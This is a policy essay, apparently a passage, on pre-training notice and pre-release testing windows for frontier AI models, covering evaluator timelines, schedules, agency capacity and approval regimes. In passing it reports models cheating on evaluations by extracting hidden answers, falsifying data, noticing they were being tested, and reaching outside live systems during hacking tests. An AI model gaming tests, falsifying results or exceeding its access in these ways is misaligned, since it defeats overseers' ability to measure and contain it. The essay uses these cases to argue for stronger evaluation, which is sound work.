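A skeptic could fairly argue that a report before training is least reliable about the capabilities that matter most. Companies can predict loss, which no official cares about for its own sake, but can't reliably predict a sudden jump in hacking ability. A bad forecast may also be worse than none. If Larkfield says its model is unlikely to reach the biology threshold, a busy agency may decide not to line up any biologists and have none ready if the forecast is wrong.

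I think the skeptic is right about single-number forecasts and about any rule that treats a forecast as proof of safety. The argument is much weaker against early reports in general. The dates, the site and the security plan are useful even if no one can predict the model's skills. An agency can also book hacking experts for July without knowing how good the model will be at hacking, as long as it knows that a large jump is possible.

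That is a reason for developers to report ranges. Instead of "likely to reach the hacking threshold", Larkfield could give a low, middle and high score on a named test, specify the tools and number of attempts, and estimate the probability that the model will cross the threshold. Officials would plan for the high score, since recent benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low and being unprepared is worse than assigning a few experts who turn out not to be needed.

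Companies could abuse ranges by making them too wide to be wrong, such as 0% to 100%. An agency can discourage this by asking for the small runs behind each range and recording how often the ranges contain the true score. About nine in ten of a company's 90% ranges should contain it, so if all of them do, the company is probably making them too wide. Each company does only a few large runs a year, so the agency would need several years to learn much from this record, unless each report forecast scores on a dozen or more tests.

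Updating forecasts helps more quickly. In the example of the two METR trends, choosing the wrong one makes a forecast wrong by a factor of three a year ahead, but by only about a third three months ahead. A company should revise its forecast at checkpoints and again after post-training, since the early version of Mythos would have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions before large training runs and hoped others would do the same. Regular updates to such predictions would give officials a record they could check.

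A forecast should not excuse a company from testing. If the European Commission grants an exemption based on a forecast, it would be wise to keep the exemption temporary until it has seen results from the finished model, because forecasts have missed by so much since 2024.

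## How much notice do evaluators need?

Outside evaluators need notice to prepare for a new model, and then access to the model itself. Developers have mostly given them a week or two of access, and sometimes only three days. Earlier notice gives evaluators more time to prepare, but it doesn't lengthen their access unless the developer also shares the model earlier or releases it later.

### How long evaluators have had

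Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* records that METR had an earlier checkpoint of that model for seven days in early 2025. METR ran quick experiments and compared the results with OpenAI's. For o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released that April, OpenAI says METR's work took 15 days, while METR says it took three weeks. METR's figure appears in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked.

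METR's window with GPT-5 is the longest recent one on that list. METR received a first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7.

Anthropic has given evaluators less time. UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. The institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days before the launch in February 2026, according to Anthropic's system card. UK AISI found no attempts by Opus 4.6 to sabotage safety research, but warned that its tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

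Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reached no conclusion about Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo saw no egregious misbehavior in preliminary tests, but the model said so often that it was probably in a test that Apollo doubted the results meant much. Better experiments would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

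Testing windows did not get longer later in 2026. OpenAI says Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's September release. That month, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers complained that they were getting days instead of weeks.

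| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | First access four weeks before release; three weeks of work | miclchen |
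| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio (biology tests) | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |
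| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK AISI | None | Ticong |

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days (28 calendar days) is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. The GPT-5 window was 28 days, although METR worked for only three weeks of it. UK AISI had less than a sixth of the EU figure with Opus 4.6.

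These cases may not be typical, because many companies never publish how long testers had. Some testers have had much longer with unfinished models. OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch on May 13.

### Where the time goes

Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run public benchmarks and try familiar techniques, but they rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

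New tests matter more as models become too capable for the old ones. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tried on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Another month with the same tasks would hardly have helped, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on. It could have started building those before GPT-5.6 Sol existed.

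Good tests can also be expensive. The testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and an evaluator could hardly raise that money and find the sellers in a week.

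The company and the evaluator also have to agree on confidentiality, what the evaluator may publish and how to contain the model. Rushing these agreements is dangerous. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached other organizations' live systems during hacking tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left test systems connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A company and its evaluator can settle nearly all of these terms before the model exists.

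Testing takes less time if the company provides more capacity. Suppose an evaluator wants 1,000 attempts at long tasks, and each attempt takes six hours. The work takes 12.5 days with 20 attempts running at once, or 30 hours with 200. Axios reports that evaluators often share one connection with a usage cap. A higher cap can therefore help more than a longer testing window.

Apollo had plenty of capacity for two of its three days with Astra, and in one experiment it completed 30,000 runs. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 runs under ordinary conditions (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at its two highest reasoning settings, Astra also said in 41% to 51% of samples that it was probably in a test. Apollo had too little time to work out what these results meant, and concluded that the low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence either way.

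Studies with human participants take the longest. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers need ethical approval, volunteers, a laboratory and then weeks of experiments. Even recruiting experts to question a model is slow. OpenAI began looking for people to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch.

After the tests, evaluators have to read transcripts, check for cheating and write up what they found. METR took 22 days to go from its first GPT-5 checkpoint to preliminary results, which left OpenAI six days before release. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it took ten days, partly because METR could build on its GPT-5 assessment. Evaluators need much less preparation for a modest improvement on a model they already know.

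If the testing window closes on launch day, companies have no time before release to fix what the tests reveal, and evaluators have no time to check the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that UK AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this.

### A worked schedule

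Suppose a company starts training on day 0, finishes base training on day 35 and post-training on day 95, and plans to release the model on day 110. Suppose also that evaluators need 60 days to prepare and 28 days to test. The 28 days match the EU's figure. The 60 days are an assumption, since preparation might take ten days for a small update or six months for a laboratory study.

The table compares four kinds of notice. For quarterly filings like those in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, it gives the latest dates for a company that plans its run ten weeks ahead and for one that plans two weeks ahead.

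| Notice | Arrives | Evaluators ready | Time with the near-final model before release | 28-day test ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before training | Day −60 | Day 0 | 15 days | Day 123 |
| At the start of training | Day 0 | Day 60 | 15 days | Day 123 |
| Quarterly, run planned ten weeks ahead | Day 20 | Day 80 | 15 days | Day 123 |
| Quarterly, run planned two weeks ahead | Day 75 | Day 135 | None | Day 163 |
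| 30 days before release | Day 80 | Day 140 | None | Day 168 |

With 30 days' notice, evaluators would still be preparing when the model was released. They could skip the preparation and spend 15 days running their old tests, which is roughly what happens now.

Notice by day 35 gives the same result as notice 60 days before training. Either way, the evaluators are ready by day 95 but finish 13 days late, because the near-final model exists for only 15 days before release. Notice at the start of training allows up to 95 days of preparation, so earlier notice helps evaluators who need longer, such as a team setting up a laboratory study.

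Notice before training also helps evaluators who want to test the base model as soon as it exists on day 35. With 60 days of preparation, they would have to hear about the run by day −25. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues for testing during training, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests just before public release are not enough.

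### Finding the missing 13 days

The company could delay the release to day 123, or release the model to selected customers on day 110 and to everyone else on day 123. OpenAI staged Astra's release similarly, although it planned to move from selected organizations to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A staged release limits how many people can misuse the model while testing continues, but the selected customers still get a model that evaluators haven't finished testing.

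Alternatively, the company could hand over a checkpoint on day 82, when post-training has 13 days left. The evaluators would use it to get their software working and run their first tests, then switch to the near-final model on day 95. If the company also wants ten days for repairs and retesting, the evaluators have to start on day 72.

Results from a checkpoint can be misleading, as they were with the early version of Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a lot during a 20-day window. But UK AISI later found that its results on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the final model. Evaluators can use a checkpoint for most of the slow work, provided they repeat the most important tests on the version the company will release.

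An eight-week laboratory study would have to begin by day 54, when post-training is only a third complete, to finish before release. Finding that the unfinished model helps novices would be a useful warning, but finding no help would be weak evidence about the released model. Researchers could also run the study on the company's previous model and use short tests to see how much better the new one is.

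The schedule assumes a long training run with a clear start. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, claims that Astra's successor already existed when Astra was released and that OpenAI could do most of the training within a week. With the same 15 days between training and release, notice on the first day of training would give evaluators only 22 days. They would always need to have tests ready for the next model, and the company would have to notify them while it was still planning the update.

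Evaluators' capacity could also become a bottleneck. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* puts the time between Anthropic's releases at a month or two. If six developers each released a model every two months, an agency would have 36 models a year to test. Testing each one for 28 days would occupy about three teams all year, and preparation would occupy another six if every model needed 60 days of new work. Full preparation and testing for every release is unrealistic, so agencies would probably reserve it for models likely to be much more capable than the last.

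### Are 14, 30 or 90 days enough?

President Trump's June order provides for up to 30 days of access, compared with 90 in the draft and the 14 that some companies wanted, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

In the worked schedule, a 14-day rule gives evaluators the near-final model from day 96 and causes no delay, but they get half the testing time they need and no time to check repairs. That may be enough for a small update if they already have good tests and a fast connection. METR had roughly that much time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Fourteen days is too short for a model that has new abilities or often recognizes when it is being tested.

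A 30-day rule starts on day 80, when the model is still in post-training. If the company may share a checkpoint first, evaluators get 15 days with the checkpoint and 15 with the near-final version, and the release stays on schedule. If the rule requires the near-final version for all 30 days, the release moves to day 125. Either way, evaluators can complete a 28-day test only if they have already finished preparing. The June order gives them no warning before the access window opens, so they would spend some of the 30 days preparing.

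A 90-day rule starts on day 20, in the middle of base training, when there is little worth testing. To give evaluators the near-final model for 90 days, the company would have to delay release by 75 days, to day 185. At the rate METR measured in November, the leading models' time horizons would grow by about 60% during that delay. They would grow by about 10% during the 15-day delay under the stricter 30-day rule. Companies are right that having to give evaluators 90 days of access to a finished model would seriously handicap them.

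Their other arguments for short windows are weaker. Longer access takes up engineers' time and gives people more chances to leak the release date or the model's abilities. But *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions why ordinary API access should require much engineering. A company could also reduce the burden by appointing one person to deal with evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. Leaks are a real risk, but a company has already accepted most of it by trusting an evaluator with its model for 14 days.

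A 90-day notice period makes much more sense. Notice on day 20 gives evaluators their 60 days to prepare, so they are ready on day 80, just as a 30-day access window opens. Combining the draft and the final order would therefore have worked better than either does alone.

One weakness of counting back from the release is that the company can change the date. If it released the model on day 95 instead, evaluators who heard on day 20 would have 15 days to test after preparing. Counting from the start of training is safer because that date has already passed. It also stops a company from claiming that it had not yet decided when to release the model.

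Evaluators can't insist on any of these periods while access is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited connections because they have to stay on good terms with companies.

### Waiting periods in other industries

Other US regulators have decades of experience with waiting periods. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply it. This happens in about 2% to 3% of reported mergers, and those investigations often last around a year. Most companies therefore face a short, predictable delay, and the agencies spend their time on the few mergers that concern them.

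A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days beforehand, and the agency can extend its review by up to 90 more. Until 2016, the company could go ahead if the agency didn't act in that time. Congress then required the agency to decide on every new chemical, and reviews have since often run well past the deadline. A similar rule for AI models would need enough evaluators from the start, or its reviews would run late too.

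A drug company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration to run a clinical trial can begin testing on people 30 days later unless the agency orders a hold. Most trials go ahead on time. The agency can also stop a trial after it has begun, so it can still act on a problem it missed in the first 30 days. Withdrawing an AI model after release would be much harder, and impossible if anyone could download the weights.

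The Federal Aviation Administration has 180 days to decide on a rocket launch license once it accepts the application. Companies usually consult the agency long before they apply, much as a developer could warn evaluators before a model is ready. Reviews can still cause long delays. SpaceX said its Starship rocket was ready for its fifth flight in early August 2024, but the agency did not approve the launch until October.

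Reviewers in all four systems work mainly from evidence that the applicant supplies. AI evaluators often have to build and run the tests themselves, on a model that may change during testing, so they can do less in 30 days than a merger lawyer can. The merger system's extensions would still be useful for AI. A company could give evaluators 28 days by default and longer if they found something alarming or could not interpret their results. Opus 4.6 would have been a good candidate for an extension, since Apollo had said it needed time for more experiments.

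## How would regulators use the reports?

No agency yet receives detailed reports before training, so nobody has a tested procedure for handling them. Here is how one might work for an imaginary company, Larkfield AI. Larkfield filed its report on January 15, 2027, and plans to start training on March 1 and give CAISI the finished model on July 9. Suppose the law requires notice, updates and access for testers, but gives CAISI no power to stop the run or the release.

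### One report, from January to August

By January 20, a CAISI official has confirmed receipt, checked that Larkfield filled in every line, and compared its figures for chips, tokens and computation. The official should return an incomplete report the same day, because two weeks of letters about missing entries would use up nearly a third of the 45 days before training.

The official then looks at earlier runs. Say Larkfield's last model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train and turned out better at hacking than the company had forecast. The new one will take three times as much computation, and Larkfield already expects it to reach the hacking threshold, so CAISI should plan for a model that goes well past it.

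CAISI can't test every model thoroughly, so it has to rank them. A run should rank higher if the company expects to reach a risk threshold, if it plans to use far more computation than last time, if its security looks weak for the model it expects to build, or if the training data include dangerous material. Larkfield's run meets all of these criteria except the last.

CAISI's most useful follow-up question is about security. Larkfield will have checkpoints from mid-March but won't reach RAND's fourth security level until May 1. On January 25, CAISI asks whether the company can bring the upgrade forward. It also asks who checks the 70% of training-code changes that no engineer reviews. Larkfield replies that it can't get the security equipment any sooner, but agrees to review more of the code. CAISI has to accept this because it has no power to require changes.

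CAISI also books a hacking team, a secure site and classified computers for July. In a June 2026 commentary on federal oversight for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan expects shortages of experts and classified computing to limit CAISI more than a shortage of raw computing power. CAISI staff need clearances to see what other agencies know about weapons and cyberattacks. A top-secret clearance can take more than six months, so a specialist hired in January might not have one by July.

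The report also helps CAISI choose tests. To test hacking, CAISI prepares simulated networks and unpublished software flaws. Larkfield removed genetic sequences from its data, so a short biology test may be enough to check its forecast. If it had kept them, CAISI would start recruiting volunteers for a laboratory study in January. CAISI can also use some existing tests, such as DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built in partnership with it (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). It also needs people to read what the model did at each step to catch cheating, which the AI Security Institute said in July 2026 it had found in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

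Suppose the fourth checkpoint reaches the hacking threshold on April 18. Larkfield stops training and tells CAISI by April 22. CAISI tests the checkpoint for three days and gets a similar result. Larkfield resumes training on May 1 with the new security in place. Because of the 13-day delay, CAISI moves its booking to July 22.

The checkpoint result also lets CAISI give a specific warning to the agencies that defend computer networks. If the four-week test ends on August 18 and Larkfield releases the model the next day, those agencies will have had 119 days' warning. How much that helps depends on how fast they work. Britain's central monitoring service has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. At 50 days, a 30-day warning would have been too short to fix even a weakness found on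 the first day.

The final test uses the version that Larkfield intends to sell. CAISI repeats the most important checkpoint tests, passes on its findings and checks any fixes. It then compares the results with the January forecast to help it judge Larkfield's next forecast.

### Who would do the work?

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers or contractors.

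CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is much larger. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, apparently because it leaves out the loan to CAISI.

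The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Far fewer of them can test a model, because the total includes lawyers, economists and administrators. The Office has turned to contractors for technical help.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | About $15 million a year | £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| **Staff** | Budget would cover about 43 at most | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in all roles (2025) |
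| **Models tested** | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models from November 2023 to December 2025 | No published total |
| **Can it demand access?** | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |

The British total comes from techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). None of the three bodies appears to publish how many of its staff hold security clearances.

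These figures allow a rough estimate of how many models each body could assess at once. Suppose a full assessment takes eight specialists 88 days (60 to prepare and 28 to test), and each body can spare half its technical staff. UK AISI could then assess six models at a time, or about 25 a year. If CAISI has 30 technical staff, it could assess almost two at a time, or about eight a year. The AI Office might manage one or two at a time with its own staff.

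If developers released 36 models a year, even UK AISI would have to give some of them only a short test. It has tested about 15 models a year, and the tests whose length is public lasted about a week.

More money would help. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. The president has requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million at a committee session in late June but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Britain announced another £120 million for UK AISI in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

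The agencies could also divide the work. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. But UK AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By October, UK AISI was testing the latest models again, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to a British minister (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). CAISI couldn't safely leave Larkfield's biology tests to UK AISI if another part of the US government might block them in July.

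### Reports that nobody reads

Reading reports takes far less work than testing models. One analyst spending two days on each report could read all 36 in under four months, so if reports go unread, a lack of money is probably not the reason.

A report that nobody reads can be worse than no report, because the company can say after an accident that it told the government, and officials elsewhere may assume that someone checked. Governments do ignore warnings. IFP writes, for example, that the federal government was largely unprepared for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 after more than a year of warnings that models would soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank executives. Weeks after Mythos's release, the agency that defends critical infrastructure had no access to it.

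Officials can also read a finding and ignore it. In 2026 the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that a contest among the president's advisers drove the decision and that CAISI's results had little influence. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't see what it found.

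A reporting law could give a named official ten working days to sign a short assessment stating whether CAISI will test the model and why. CAISI would also publish how many reports it received, how many it assessed on time and how many led to a test. Congress could use those totals to see whether the agency was keeping up, and they would reveal no trade secrets.

### From notice to approval

Under a notice rule, if CAISI reads Larkfield's report and thinks the run is a mistake, it can only say so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, posted in July 2025) describes four phases in which governments might gain more power. Companies would begin by giving notice. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that governments require for nuclear power plants. Independent assessors might review it.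 Eventually companies might need approval for certain runs, and regulators would refuse if they weren't confident that the risks were low enough. In the last phase, regulators would also decide whether companies could release high-risk models, and could order more tests, safeguards or training first.

*Certified Safe* sets out a fuller process, with five phases and an approval at the end of each. Talks begin while the model is still an idea. A board of independent experts and senior inspectors then oversees the project. In the application to train, the company has to predict the model's scores at several checkpoints, give a range for each and show the evidence. If the regulator can't confirm that the predictions are reasonable, it will probably refuse the application.

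The two proposals differ on what should come first. *Certified Safe* suggests a government could begin with approval before release and add approval before training once theft becomes a bigger worry. That order fits the evidence better, because testers can learn much more from a finished model than from a forecast, and forecasts of dangerous abilities have been poor. Security is the exception, because an inspector can check locks, networks and staff before training starts.

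Belfield ties each step to rising capability and risk but doesn't say how much would be enough. A legislature could set conditions like these:

| New requirement | Evidence that would justify it | What the agency needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Written risk assessment before training | Companies expect models to reach risk thresholds, or their forecasts keep proving too low | Staff who can judge the assessments |
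| Approval of security before training | Thieves take a model's weights, or inspectors find security weaker than companies reported | Inspectors, and a way to find undeclared runs |
| Approval before release | Companies release models despite serious problems that government testers found | Tests with clear results, and enough staff to finish on time |
| Approval of training based on expected capability | Models cause serious harm during training or testing despite containment rules | Forecasts that reliably predict dangerous abilities |

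The events of 2026 justify the first of these requirements. Mythos's hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend, and companies now routinely expect new models to reach the companies' own risk thresholds.

The evidence for requiring approval before release is mixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, so outside testers do catch problems that companies miss. To justify a veto over releases, a government would also want to know how often companies leave those problems unfixed, but few of the findings are public.

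The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models is evidence for the last requirement, since the harm happened during testing. But a regulator couldn't yet apply that requirement sensibly, because judging Larkfield's run on expected hacking ability alone would mean relying on a forecast that could easily be off by a factor of two.

### The case against approval

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell find in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval regulation copied directly from medicine would fit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product. They would also face harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and risks that spread beyond the people who use a model. Several companies may share responsibility for one system.

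The first problem is that AI systems can change after approval. Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, but a developer can update a model every month, and a customer can give it new tools the next day. *Certified Safe* proposes certifying the model but not the systems that others build around it. This would keep the regulator's job manageable but ignore the tools and software that can make a model much more dangerous.

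Uncertainty is harder to deal with. A drug trial can measure how often patients get liver damage, but no comparable trial could show that a model will never help cause a catastrophe. *Certified Safe* calls the difficulty of demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling challenge. A regulator might respond by approving whatever passes the available tests, or by refusing everything new.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out requiring government approval. They expect governments to learn from lighter rules and better tests, and that is a good argument for collecting reports first. After a few years, an agency would know how often companies' forecasts were right and whether its own warnings were more accurate. If they weren't, it would have little reason to ask for a veto.

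Approval can also become a formality. The Federal Aviation Administration, which *Certified Safe* takes as its model, certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with 43 staff would have to rely even more on companies' tests. Independent auditors could check models instead, once there were standards to check them against. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, a company could release a covered model only after an audit confirmed that it met federal standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

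### When the agency runs out of time

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on June 2, 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block the release, and the company would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

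Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She considers that workable for most risks but not for the worst ones, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. She also points out that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If three companies submitted models in July and CAISI could test only two, the third could release its model untested. A company could improve its chances of avoiding a test by submitting in a busy week or answering questions slowly.

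OpenAI's proposal offers some protection against this. The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and federal agencies couldn't use frontier models that had not gone through a recognized evaluation. A company that released a model by default might therefore lose government sales until that evaluation was finished. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. Anthropic's rival framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

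American drug law once had a similar deadline. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The law that followed required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject one. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, which was later found to cause severe birth defects. It stayed off the market only because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress lengthened the deadline to 180 days and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it.

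Under the opposite default, no release is legal until the agency agrees, so a release could be delayed indefinitely. Understaffing can cause such delays, as it has with new chemicals, and so can politics. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. If silence meant refusal, an administration could keep a company's model off the market without giving a reason a court could review.

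A better rule would avoid both defaults. CAISI would have 30 days to evaluate the model, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. It could take another 30 days if a named official explained in writing what remained to be tested. After that, the company could release the model unless CAISI persuaded a court that the model was dangerous, but it would have to disclose that the evaluation was unfinished. If Larkfield answered every question promptly, it would wait from July 22 until September 20 at the latest, unless a court blocked the release.
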